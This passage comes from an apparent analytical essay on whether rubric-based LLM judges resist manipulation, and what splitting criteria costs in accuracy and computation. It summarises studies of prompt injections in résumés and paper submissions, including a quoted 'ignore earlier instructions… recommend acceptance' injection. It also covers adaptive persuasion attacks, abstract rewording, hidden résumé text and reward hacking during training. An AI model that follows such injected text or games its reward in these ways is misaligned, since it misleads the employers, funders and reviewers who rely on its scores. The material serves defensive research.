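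A panel can also help an operator notice an attack that it fails to stop. If two judges answer that the garden has support from neighbors and the third answers that it doesn't, code can send the application to a person. This check relies on disagreement, so it misses attacks that fool all three judges.

### From scores to ranks

Many judges rank submissions instead of comparing each one with a pass mark, so the damage also depends on the other submissions. Suppose ten garden applications all have an honest score of 55 and the charity can fund one. A single false answer worth 5 points is enough to put one of them first. If a rival has 90, even a false answer worth 20 points isn't enough. Limiting the points a false answer can add therefore gives little protection when scores are close.

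Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested how injections change ranks by asking two older models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, to rank ten artificial résumés for an IT support job. Each injection was either a sentence of unsupported praise or an order to place the candidate above everyone else. In an equal pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In a mixed pool, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places a candidate gained when only that candidate used an injection and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the candidate moved up.

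| Model and injection | Equal pool | Mixed pool, 10 years | Mixed pool, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 (86%) | 1.5 (59%) | 3.0 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, order | 4.1 (85%) | 2.0 (79%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 (7%) | 0.1 (14%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, order | 2.4 (60%) | 1.0 (49%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injections work best when candidates are similar and that differences in quality limit them on average. Averaged over the two groups, gains were smaller in the mixed pool for three of the four combinations of model and injection. The exception, which involved DeepSeek, is the most worrying result. If DeepSeek would normally rank all the more experienced candidates above the less experienced ones, the less experienced ones start in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places moves them to between first and second, ahead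 of nearly everyone with twice their experience.

Experienced candidates gained less partly because they had little room to rise. They would start in third place on average, so they could gain at most two places, and they gained almost exactly that when they gave DeepSeek an order. In the equal pool, the average candidate starts halfway between fifth and sixth place and can gain at most 4.5 places. The gains of 4.1 and 4.2 with DeepSeek are close to that limit, so a single injection nearly always put its author at or near the top.

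Baxi and colleagues also varied how many candidates cheated. With DeepSeek, the benefit shrank steadily as more candidates in the equal pool added the same text, and it had almost disappeared once eight of the ten did so. A candidate can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so if all ten cheat, their average gain has to be zero. The shrinking benefit therefore doesn't show that the model had become harder to manipulate. Honest candidates lose the most because they fall behind each new cheat.

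Unlike a ranking with a fixed number of winners, a pass mark doesn't limit the total cost unless there is also a spending limit. If every garden application contained an injection that worked, all of them would reach the pass mark of 70, and the charity would owe money to every applicant.

All ten résumés shared one prompt in these experiments, so the results don't show how much isolation and a computed score would reduce the gains. The experiments also used only two short, fixed texts and one job description. An applicant who refined the wording might do better.

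A panel of different models might offer protection if their errors are independent, because an attacker has to fool a majority. Using different models at different companies doesn't protect employers in the same way, because a job applicant may need only one employer to make a mistake. Suppose a candidate sends the same résumé to 20 employers, and the injection has a 10% chance of winning an interview at each. If the employers' models fail independently, the candidate has an 88% chance of at least one undeserved interview. If all the models fail together, the chance is only 10%, but success brings 20 interviews. The expected number of undeserved interviews is two in both cases.

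Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on what candidates write about themselves and checking borderline cases more carefully. But checking borderline cases would miss most of the less experienced candidates who gave DeepSeek an order, because they would have scored well above the cutoff.

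## Whether criterion-by-criterion judging resists manipulation in tests

Supporters of splitting a judgment into criteria argue that an injection is less likely to change the answer to a narrow question than to a broad one. An instruction to praise a paper bears directly on whether to accept it, but hardly at all on whether the paper compares its method with a strong alternative, which the model can check in the text. Skeptics reply that the model reads the same submission for every question, so a passage that changes one answer may change them all. Sahoo and colleagues' results favor the skeptics, since one injection changed the scores on at least three of seven criteria. But their models scored all seven in a single reply, so the injection had to succeed in only one call.

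### A reviewer with 54 criteria per paper

*RubricReviewer* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews machine-learning papers in three stages. It first lists the criteria for judging the paper, 53.8 on average. Forty are the same for every paper, such as whether the experiments include fair comparisons, and the rest concern the paper's field or the paper itself. The system then reviews the paper on each criterion separately. GPT-5.2 looks up related research and drafts a judgment, and a smaller model trained on human reviews writes the final version. In the last stage, the smaller model reads the abstract and all the criterion reviews, then gives an overall rating and a decision.

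Guo and colleagues tested the system's resistance by adding an instruction to the body of 200 ICLR conference submissions to ignore earlier instructions, be positive and recommend acceptance. RubricReviewer's positive verdicts rose by 1.4 percentage points and its average rating by 0.02 on a 10-point scale. Among the rival systems, which included GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt and models trained to write whole reviews, positive verdicts rose by 2.1 to 6.1 points and ratings by 0.10 to 1.03. Guo and colleagues attribute RubricReviewer's smaller increases to the split into criteria, which ties each verdict to specific content in the paper.

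A simpler explanation for the tiny change in the rating is that the rating model never received the instruction directly. The instruction was in the body of the paper, and that model reads only the abstract and the criterion reviews. Keeping untrusted text away from the final step is an advantage, but an author could put the instruction in the abstract instead. A system could also get much of this advantage without any criteria, by having one model summarize the paper and another rate the summary.

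The test also doesn't show how a computed score would behave, because a model assigns RubricReviewer's rating. The criterion reviews are free text, so an injection that controlled one could pass a message to the rating step. If code had instead weighted every criterion equally and counted the positive verdicts, the score would have risen by 1.4 points out of 100.

Even that figure doesn't show that each answer was harder to sway. A rise of 1.4 points across 54 criteria is about 0.8 of a verdict per paper. The rival systems write ordinary reviews, which covered only 8 to 14 criteria on average, and Guo and colleagues inferred the verdicts from the text. If each system's percentage covers only the criteria in its own reviews, a rise of 6.1 points over 13 criteria is also about 0.8 of a verdict. The injection may therefore have changed as many verdicts per paper on the longer list, although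 each wrong verdict does less damage there.

The attack was also weak. The grader that Deng and colleagues tested gave each answer a single label and still rejected over 90% of crude attacks, so a judge can resist a fixed instruction without separate criteria. The instruction in RubricReviewer's test was to recommend acceptance, which none of the criterion questions covers. An attacker who knew the design would have targeted those questions. One of RubricReviewer's own 40 general criteria is whether security claims were tested against adaptive attackers, and RubricReviewer's test doesn't meet that criterion.

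Training may also explain some of the resistance. A model that has learned only to write criterion reviews might be less likely to follow other instructions, although some rivals had also learned from human reviews, and one of them started from the same base model. Guo and colleagues could have helped separate these explanations by attacking a version of their trained model that wrote reviews without criteria, but they didn't. They used that version to show that the criteria improve coverage. Without them, the share of the human reviewers' concerns that the system covered fell from 80.5% to 53.2%.

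### Narrow questions under an adaptive attack

In a November 2026 experiment, Wang, Chi and Jiang (*Same Facts, Different Decision*) used a much stronger attack on judges with restricted output. They targeted Jev, the decision model that Subramanian also tested. Earlier research had found that explicit injections steered 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's choice.

Wang, Chi and Jiang tried persuasion instead. A second model wrote short comments arguing for a wrong answer, and the program labeled them as coming from outsiders. A checker threw out any comment that gave an order, claimed authority or added a fact about the case. The attacker saw Jev's probabilities after each attempt. It could build up to ten comments and make up to 100 queries per case.

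The comments changed 75 of 216 correct decisions, or 34.7%. A separate model found that the comments in 65 of those cases followed the rules. The table shows how those 65 cases were distributed.

| Type of question | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Yes/no question about a passage | 17.6% |
| Choice based on a long story | 59.7% |
| Score for the sentiment of a review | 15.5% |

The yes/no questions were much harder to sway than the choices that required a judgment about a whole story. This is probably the best evidence for splitting, but it isn't a direct test, because the questions came from different sets of texts and nobody divided one broad judgment into parts. The attacker also tuned the comments to one question at a time, so the figures don't show how often a single text would flip many answers at once.

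A rate of 17.6% is still too high for an operator to ignore, and successful attacks took only 14 queries on average. Five other decision models were more vulnerable than Jev, and attacks overturned between 47% and 67% of their correct decisions. In a smaller test on Jev, the share of decisions changed within the rules rose from 34% to 58% when a stronger model wrote the comments.

The most effective comments were arguments about what the question meant. They accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. For example, if the question in a rubric is whether a charity has "recent" accounts, an applicant can argue that accounts from three years ago are recent for a small organization. Specifying "accounts from the last 12 months" leaves less to argue about.

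Wang, Chi and Jiang also propose asking the model again without the outsiders' comments and using only that answer. This defense blocked every attack they replayed. A judge can use it for text that third parties add to a file, such as a reference, but not for the submission itself, which the judge has to read.

### Rewording an abstract

An author can also persuade a judge by rewording the submission. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI. The abstract was about 3.5% of each paper. A program generated new abstracts, had a model review the paper with each one, and started the next round from the version with the best average rating. Most attacks tried only 20 versions, which took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

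Of the program's three approaches, one kept the meaning exactly, one rewrote the abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's importance. With the best approach chosen for each paper, the rating rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of papers. Among those papers, it rose by an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini.

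Averaged over all 80 papers, these successes come to only about 0.5 and 0.3 points. Some may be luck, because each paper had three chances to pass a test that can be passed by chance up to 5% of the time. Luck could produce successes for up to 14% of papers, well short of 38%. The most effective approach was rewriting, where the instructions were to stay faithful to the paper, so exaggeration doesn't explain the result. Papers that the model had clearly rejected were the easiest to help, with a success rate above 50%.

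The models also scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and all three scores rose. A clearer abstract might deserve a higher presentation score, but it can't make the experiments sounder. Yet the soundness and contribution scores rose more than the presentation score.

This is evidence that separate criteria don't fail independently, but it isn't conclusive. The model gave all three scores in the same reply as the overall rating, so a better general impression could have raised them all. Sunkavalli's essay experiment suggests that scoring each criterion in a separate call would weaken this effect. Separate calls would help most if the model didn't see the abstract when answering questions about the experiments. RubricReviewer is vulnerable to manipulation through the abstract, because its final step reads only that part of the paper.

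Repeating the review doesn't reveal the manipulation. With the two approaches that avoided exaggeration, repeated reviews of a reworded paper agreed with each other more than reviews of the original did, so an editor might trust the inflated rating more. Switching to another model gives only partial protection, because abstracts tuned on one model also raised ratings from others, less often but by similar amounts. Combining judges can't cancel a weakness they share. In one test in *CARE* (2026), a majority vote still accepted 57.7% of one type of trick answer as correct.

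*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a similar weakness in a larger set of papers. A program edited 984 papers on language technology over ten rounds, guided by a model's reviews, and raised the overall score for 36% of them. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote both the reviews and the edits, which may have made the scores easier to raise.

### Hidden skills in real résumés

The attacks that job applicants use mostly supply false or hidden facts, and splitting a judgment into separate criteria does little against those. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports a search of 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ. A program looked for text that a reader couldn't see, such as tiny or background-colored type, and a language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation. The program flagged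 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

The researchers treat 1% as a minimum, because their program could have missed some hidden text. But their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, such as decorative text in a template. Without those, the share is closer to 0.9%. The program looked only for hidden text, so the figure doesn't count false claims in visible text.

Data injections made up 90.5% of the cases in the newer set of résumés and 95.7% in the older set, which goes back to 2019. Hidden lists of skills were the most common kind. Applicants were already hiding skills in 2019, before screening with language models became common, probably to fool keyword searches. In a test set of 10,000 résumés, two general-purpose detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the injected ones, and a third caught 87% but was wrong about more than 99% of the résumés it flagged.

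The researchers suggest that sorting a résumé into fields before scoring it discards crude instructions, while a hidden skill goes straight into the skills field. This plausibly explains why applicants prefer data injection, but the researchers didn't test it. They also had no data on whether any injection changed a hiring decision.

Restricting the model's output can't stop it from accepting a false claim, such as the invented control group in the lab report. If a candidate with one year of Python experience hides a line claiming ten, the model copies 10 from the text onto the recruiter's form. The format check accepts any whole number, and code confirms that 10 exceeds the minimum of five, so an unqualified candidate passes.

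Adding facts to a case can change a restricted judge's decisions. Wang, Chi and Jiang also ran JevOut, an earlier attack that can insert new facts. It changed 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions, and 99 of its 125 successes contained new facts. Some of the changed answers may have been right given those facts, just as 10 was the right number to enter on the recruiter's form.

Splitting may even help a candidate who lies. A judge that reads the whole résumé to give one verdict might flag ten years of claimed experience as unlikely for someone who finished school last year. A judge that answers one narrow question per call is less likely to compare the dates. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in RubricReviewer, which reviews each criterion independently and so misses connections that human reviewers would use. The recruiter can recover some of this protection by having code compare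 the claimed years with the graduation date.

### The same images under different scoring methods

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image judges, comes closest to a controlled comparison. The researchers changed images too slightly for a person to notice, then had the same model score the altered images using several methods. In some methods, the model answered a single yes/no question, and the probability of the favorable answer was the score. Others split the judgment into several questions and combined the answers, and a third group had the model give a rating.

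The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after the attack, for one method of each kind. Both models are small and open, with 7 billion parameters. In the matching task, they judged how well an image fit its description. In the safety task, the images were harmful and the attacker wanted them to pass as safe.

| Model and task | Single yes/no question | Split questions | Direct rating |
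|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, matching | 63 → 99 | 87 → 98 | 89 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, matching | 75 → 89 | 82 → 97 | 82 → 93 |
| LLaVA-1.5, safety | 62 → 83 | 60 → 61 | 78 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, safety | 46 → 86 | 82 → 99 | 28 → 83 |

The tests don't clearly support either side of the dispute. When Qwen2.5-VL judged safety, the attack achieved 93% of the possible gain against split questions and 77% against the direct rating. The split score rose by fewer points (17, compared with 55), but it started at 82 and could rise by only 18. When LLaVA-1.5 judged matching, the attack achieved 85% of the possible gain against split questions and just 7% against the direct rating. Splitting clearly helped only when LLaVA-1.5 judged safety, where the split score rose by one point.

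The attack also had an advantage against the split matching method, because Wang, Pang and colleagues designed it to make the model answer "yes" to narrow questions and generated those questions with the same tool that the method uses. The scoring methods also differ in wording and formulas, so splitting is only one possible cause of the differences in their results. The results may not apply to stronger models. GPT-5's ratings rose by less than one point when the researchers gave it the images they had altered to fool Qwen2.5-VL.

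### The missing comparison

An LLM judge can give one overall verdict, answer all the criteria together in one call, or answer each criterion in a separate call. No published experiment on text seems to have compared all three designs using the same model and attacks designed for each. Most attack studies test a single design. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, for example, the graders had a rubric but gave each answer one overall grade.

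A researcher could run the comparison with four designs.

| Design | Model calls per submission | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole verdict | One | Model |
| All criteria in one call | One | Code |
| Separate calls, then a model's rating | One per criterion, plus one | Model |
| Separate calls, computed score | One per criterion | Code |

Comparing the first two designs would show what computing the score in code adds when the model makes only one call, and comparing the second and fourth would show what isolation adds when code computes the score. RubricReviewer resembles the third design, but it was tested against systems that also differed from it in many other ways. All four designs should use the same model, submissions and rubric.

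The attacks need to be adaptive, with a program writing and revising them separately for each design, because an instruction to recommend acceptance is a poor test of a judge that never makes recommendations. The program should get the same number of attempts against each design and receive only the final score, as many real applicants would. It should try instructions, false facts and rewording, since a judge that resists one may not resist the others.

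The designs should start from similar scores on honest submissions, so that none has more room for gains than another, as happened in the image experiment. Repeated runs without an attack would show how much the scores vary by chance. The researcher should also check each design's accuracy on honest submissions, because a judge that answers "no" to everything would look perfectly secure. The most important measurements are how many submissions cross the pass mark and which answers flip together.

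This experiment is affordable. About 200 submissions per design would usually be enough to detect a drop in the attack's success rate from 20% to 10%. Testing four designs against three kinds of attack would therefore take 2,400 attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues paid about $1 per attack with small commercial models. If separate calls for ten criteria make an attack ten times as expensive, the total would be about $13,000.

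Judging each criterion in a separate call adds little security if the answers flip together as often as they do in a single call. Until someone tests this, an operator should assume that one passage can flip every answer the model gives, and set caps and hard gates accordingly.

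## What criterion-by-criterion judging costs in accuracy and computation

Splitting a judgment into criteria can also make it less accurate on honest submissions. Defenders of judging work as a whole argue that its quality depends on how the parts fit together, which a sum of separate answers can miss. Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their baby has a fever, and a judge scores the reply on 30 equally weighted criteria. A reply that covers fluids, clothing, thermometers and 26 other points but never says when to go to the hospital would score 97 out of 100, even though a doctor reading the whole reply would fail it.

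### What a fixed sum can miss

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, using an LLM judge's scores as the reward. They kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how the reward combined them. Another model then scored the answers on criteria written by doctors and not used in training.

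| How the reward combined the criteria | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate yes/no answers | 26.0 |
| Groups that count only if the answer meets every criterion in the group | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 |

Adding up the scores for each criterion did worst, but it accounts for less than half of the 28.1 lost points, since scoring the checklist as a whole recovered only 10.7. On science questions, the same two changes recovered at most 3.2 points. Training also exaggerates the problem, because the model had 300 rounds to learn which criteria were easy to satisfy, while a student hands in an essay once.

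The grouped version shows that a computed score doesn't have to be a plain sum. Code can require a reply to meet several criteria together, much as the charity's cap stops a garden without land permission from passing. But the operator has to think of each rule in advance, and nobody can list every way an essay's conclusion might contradict paragraphs that are each sound. The operator could add a question about whether the argument holds together, but an author could probably sway the judge's answer to such a broad question more easily.

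In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared combining criteria with a formula and letting the judge combine them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the formula, the judge answered yes or no to each criterion and code took a weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Without it, the judge read the same list and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how the trained models did on a set of health conversations and a multiple-choice science test.

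| Reward | Health | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Formula, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Formula, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Rating with a rubric by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Rating with a rubric by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The rating beat the formula with both sets of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a model balances criteria better than fixed, hand-written weights do. But their weights were a simple default, and the 1-to-10 scale allowed partial credit, which the yes/no answers did not. Either could explain some of the gap. The criteria clearly helped in health, where the rating did worst without them. Guo and colleagues also found that RubricReviewer did worse without its criteria, even though a model gives its final rating.

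The most accurate design in these tests may therefore be a model that reads a detailed rubric and then gives the whole verdict. But with this design, an attacker again needs only one successful injection to control all 100 points.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Both training experiments measured judges indirectly, through the models they trained. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured the verdicts directly. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

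One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gave July 1923 for the bridge and October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate answer gave only the 1923 date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the candidate answer into claims and checked each one, it found nothing wrong and answered "supported". It detected the missing date when it judged the answer as a whole, and also when it split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered each one.

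The table shows accuracy on 400 such answers from ASQA, a set of questions that need multi-part answers. Zhang didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a split reference.

| Judge | Split the candidate | Whole verdict | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

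Zhang gave every design the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, then checked other explanations for why the whole-verdict design was more accurate than the split-candidate design. On a sample of 50 answers, Opus had an accuracy of 88% to 94% with three wordings of the whole-verdict prompt. It had an accuracy of 78% with each of three wordings of the split-candidate prompt, including one that explicitly mentioned completeness. Changing the length limit on the judge's reply didn't close the gap either.

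The gap was smaller on QAMPARI, where answers are lists, and judging the whole answer at once was more accurate by 1.8 to 7 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer into claims was more accurate by 0.5 to 3.3 points, perhaps because checking claims one at a time exposes contradictions.

A grading rubric resembles the split reference because it lists what a good answer should contain before anyone reads the answer. The ASQA results are therefore encouraging for rubrics, but the test suited that design unusually well. Zhang made the partly supported answers from half of the expected answers, so a judge that looks for each of the reference's claims does almost the same check that the labels are based on. Zhang also relabeled 60 answers by hand, accepting ones that were correct but incomplete. Measured against those labels, splitting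 the reference came last with all three judges tested.

Checking support is also only part of grading. It is much more like marking a factual exam than judging whether an essay is original or a research plan is promising. Every design in the study had the model choose the final label in a single call, so the results don't measure the effects of isolation or a computed score.

### How reliably a model checks one criterion

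A score can't be better than the answers it is computed from. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for testing those answers. It has 2,458 cases, each with a long piece of work by an AI model, one criterion, and a human verdict on whether the work meets it. Two groups of people labeled every case separately, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

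Balanced accuracy averages a judge's success on met and unmet criteria, so guessing gets 50%. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on records of coding agents at work, with 89.4%. The human labelers averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records when compared with the final labels, so the best models from spring 2026 were about as reliable as trained people. Smaller judges did worse, especially on coding, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6%.

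Real rubrics may give worse results than those Peng and colleagues tested, because they removed ambiguous criteria and those that combined several conditions. Judges still made mistakes, either accepting work that met only part of a criterion or adding demands that the criterion didn't contain.

Small error rates add up over a long rubric. If a judge gets each of 20 answers right 94.7% of the time, it makes about one mistake per report on average. If the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about a third of the time. When the answers are weighted equally and summed, each mistake raises or lowers the total by 5 points out of 100, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

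A judge's mistakes do more harm when a submission has to meet every criterion. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives the example of ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct work. Together they pass only about 60% of it, although no single check looks faulty. In one of the paper's tests, a model-written checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports when they had to satisfy every check. Allowing one "no" raised this to 69.4% without changing any of the judge's answers. Requiring a submission to meet every criterion in a group can prevent easy points from hiding a serious failure, but long groups will reject good work. An operator should keep groups short and include only criteria that the judge answers reliably.

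The output schema can also lower accuracy if it forces the judge to begin with "true" or "false", because the judge can't reason first. In *RubricEval* (2026), a test of how well judges check whether a reply followed instructions, letting two judges reason before each verdict raised their balanced accuracy by 8.4 and 6.7 percentage points. To keep that gain, the operator can let the judge write its reasons first and have code discard them, so that any injected message in them reaches nobody.

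### Putting several criteria in one call

An operator can save money by batching, which means asking several questions in one call. Peng and colleagues tested this on a fifth of RuVerBench. The table shows how many percentage points batching changed balanced accuracy on coding records, compared with one criterion per call, for four of the six models they tested.

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
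|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

All six models lost accuracy when they judged four or five criteria in one call. The individual figures are noisy because this part of the benchmark has about 170 coding criteria, of which probably only about 30 are unmet. One extra mistake on an unmet criterion can lower the score by nearly two points, but noise of that size can't explain losses of 20 points or more.

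Judging four criteria in one call changed accuracy on research reports by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. The reports average 7,100 tokens. The coding records average 49,400, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread over dozens of steps. Peng and colleagues suggest that making several decisions about a text as long as a coding record overburdens the judge.

Length can't be the whole explanation. *RubricEval* used short exchanges, and its two judges still did 7 to 12 points better with separate calls than with the whole checklist in one. But Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no difference with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Over 3,434 judgments from most of their test sets, it was 0.5 points less accurate with the whole rubric in one call, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator has to measure the loss on their own judge and material.

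### Why repeated votes leave some errors in place

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer corrects random slips. If a judge has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, a majority of three independent votes is correct with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

If a judge answers a question correctly with probability *p*, independently each time, the majority of three votes is correct 97.2% of the time when *p* = 0.9 but only 21.6% of the time when *p* = 0.3. When a judge usually gets a question wrong, voting makes the wrong answer more likely.

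In RuVerBench, three votes changed accuracy by −0.2 to +0.9 points on research reports and raised it by 0.4 to 3.3 points on coding. Going beyond five votes added little, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points on coding with nine votes. It answered about a fifth of the coding criteria wrongly in most of its nine runs, and on those criteria a single vote was right only 10.5% of the time.

An injection can cause the same kind of consistent error, because the judge reads it again on every vote. Adding a different model may help more than repeating the vote with the same one. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average in research and 20.6% in coding. These figures are more encouraging for mixed panels than Kohli's, although they describe errors on honest work.

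### The price of 60 calls

A funder who checks 20 criteria separately, with three votes on each, makes 60 calls per application instead of one. If the application is 7,100 tokens long, like a RuVerBench research report, reading it 60 times takes 426,000 input tokens.

Each call processes the same application, and caching can avoid repeating that work. The model's provider stores the result of processing a text and reuses it, at a lower price, when another call begins with the same text, so the application has to come before the question. Caching doesn't weaken isolation, because each call still contains only its own question.

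The table assumes 50 tokens per question and that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. The last column converts cached tokens into the equivalent number of full-price tokens.

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Equivalent full-price tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 criteria together | 1 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Five criteria per call | 4 | 29,400 | 10,200 |
| One criterion per call | 20 | 143,000 | 21,600 |
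| One criterion per call, three votes | 60 | 429,000 | 52,000 |

Caching reduces the input cost of the 60-call design from 53 times that of a single call to about 6 times. It doesn't reduce the output cost, which matters if the judge gives reasons for every answer. Code can also skip the third vote whenever the first two agree, since the third can't change the majority. If each vote is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, this reduces the average from 60 calls to 42.

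The funder could also send each question with only the relevant part of the application, which limits both injections and cost. If that part is a tenth of the text, 60 calls need about 46,000 input tokens without caching, which is slightly cheaper than caching the whole application. However, the judge may miss evidence in a section it didn't receive.

More model calls don't guarantee better verdicts. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) compared four ways of judging whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer, all with the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One method made about 15 calls per task, used 173,000 tokens, and was right 78.7% of the time, as often as a method that made one call and used 16,600 tokens. The paper's method, which gives the judge a rubric suited to the task, was right 84.0% of the time with three calls and 19,100 tokens.

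Batching therefore saves money but reduces accuracy and isolation. When five questions share a call, a passage aimed at one of them can influence the other four. Caching weakens the case for batching, because grouping criteria in fives saves 79% of the input cost of separate calls without caching but 53% with it. An operator with a limited budget could give hard gates and heavily weighted criteria their own calls and batch the minor ones. Extra votes are a lower priority than separate calls, since in RuVerBench's coding test they gained at most a few points, while separate calls often gained more than 20.

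### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes/no answer also discards partial credit. Suppose a lab report gives units for nine of its ten measurements. If the question is whether measurements have units, the student gets either all 25 marks or none. The answer also hides the judge's uncertainty, because a borderline "yes" counts as much as an obvious one.

Software can recover the uncertainty by reading the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Suppose one report's four criteria have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 55% and 10%, and another's have 60%, 55%, 51% and 40%. Counting every probability above 50% as a "yes" gives both reports 75 marks. Averaging the probabilities gives 62.5 and 51.5.

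Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared yes/no answers with probabilities in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. Their judges scored groups of responses on several criteria, and the correct order depended on how many criteria each response truly met. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, yes/no answers put 62.8% of the groups in fully correct order on one dataset, compared with 85.1% for probabilities. Much of the difference came from ties. Yes/no answers identified the best response almost as often as probabilities did (95.0% against 96.6%), so an employer with one vacancy would lose little by using them.

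Weights can break some ties, but they do not reliably improve the ranking. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the dataset's official weights improved the ranking in four, worsened it in four and made no difference in two.

Using probabilities weakens security because, as with GIM's confidence ratings, an injection can gain points just by making the judge more confident. The most it can add on one criterion is still that criterion's weight, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Fan and colleagues also tested raw confidence scores, which have no such limit, so one extreme score could outweigh several others. Their method caps the scores, but it sets the cap using all the responses in the group, so one candidate's text could slightly change another's score. An operator who wants to keep each candidate's score independent of the others' text would need to fix any cap in advance.

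Finer criteria restore partial credit without changing the yes/no format. The teacher could ask separately about units for plant height, water and temperature. Each wrong answer from the judge would then change the mark less, but the rubric would need more calls to the judge, and a cheating student would have more answers to try to change.

Scoring a criterion on a short ordered scale takes no more calls than a yes-or-no judgment. In *ActReview* (2026), a system that trains models to write useful peer reviews, a judge scores each requirement from 1 to 5, then code converts the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and applies the weights. Constrained decoding can enforce such a scale as easily as a yes or no.

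Judges use scales differently. When the judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* rated reports on a general 1-to-5 scale and only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. When six specific, hand-written checks were each scored from 1 to 5 and a 4 or better was accepted, 95.8% of the correct reports passed, the same as with yes/no answers. Peng and colleagues chose yes/no labels for RuVerBench partly because people find graded ones harder to apply consistently. A teacher who wants a scale should therefore define each level by something a reader can count, such as whether none, some or all of the measurements have units.

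## What happens when authors or trained models optimize against fixed criteria

A judge can go wrong even if nobody injects instructions, because people and models adjust their work to whatever earns points. A student who knows that a lab report gets 25 marks for discussing a source of error will put a sentence about error in every report, whether or not the error mattered. Authors do the same when they repeatedly reword an abstract until an AI reviewer rates it higher. The resulting text may contain no instructions or false statements for a filter to remove.

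Reinforcement learning automates this. In GRPO, a common training method, a model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16, and an LLM judge scores them. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that beat the group's average. If one answer contains a phrase that the judge overrates, the phrase becomes slightly more common in the next round. After hundreds of rounds it may be in every answer, although nobody planned an attack. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better.

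Small weights give less protection here than they do against a single injection. GRPO turns each score into

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three answers score 60 and a fourth, equally good, scores 64 because of a false "yes" on a minor criterion. Normalized within the group, the fourth answer's score is +1.73 and the others' are −0.58. These numbers would be the same if the false "yes" had been worth 40 points instead of 4. Scores in real groups vary more, so a bigger undeserved gain does raise the normalized score more, but a small one can still steer training if it recurs.

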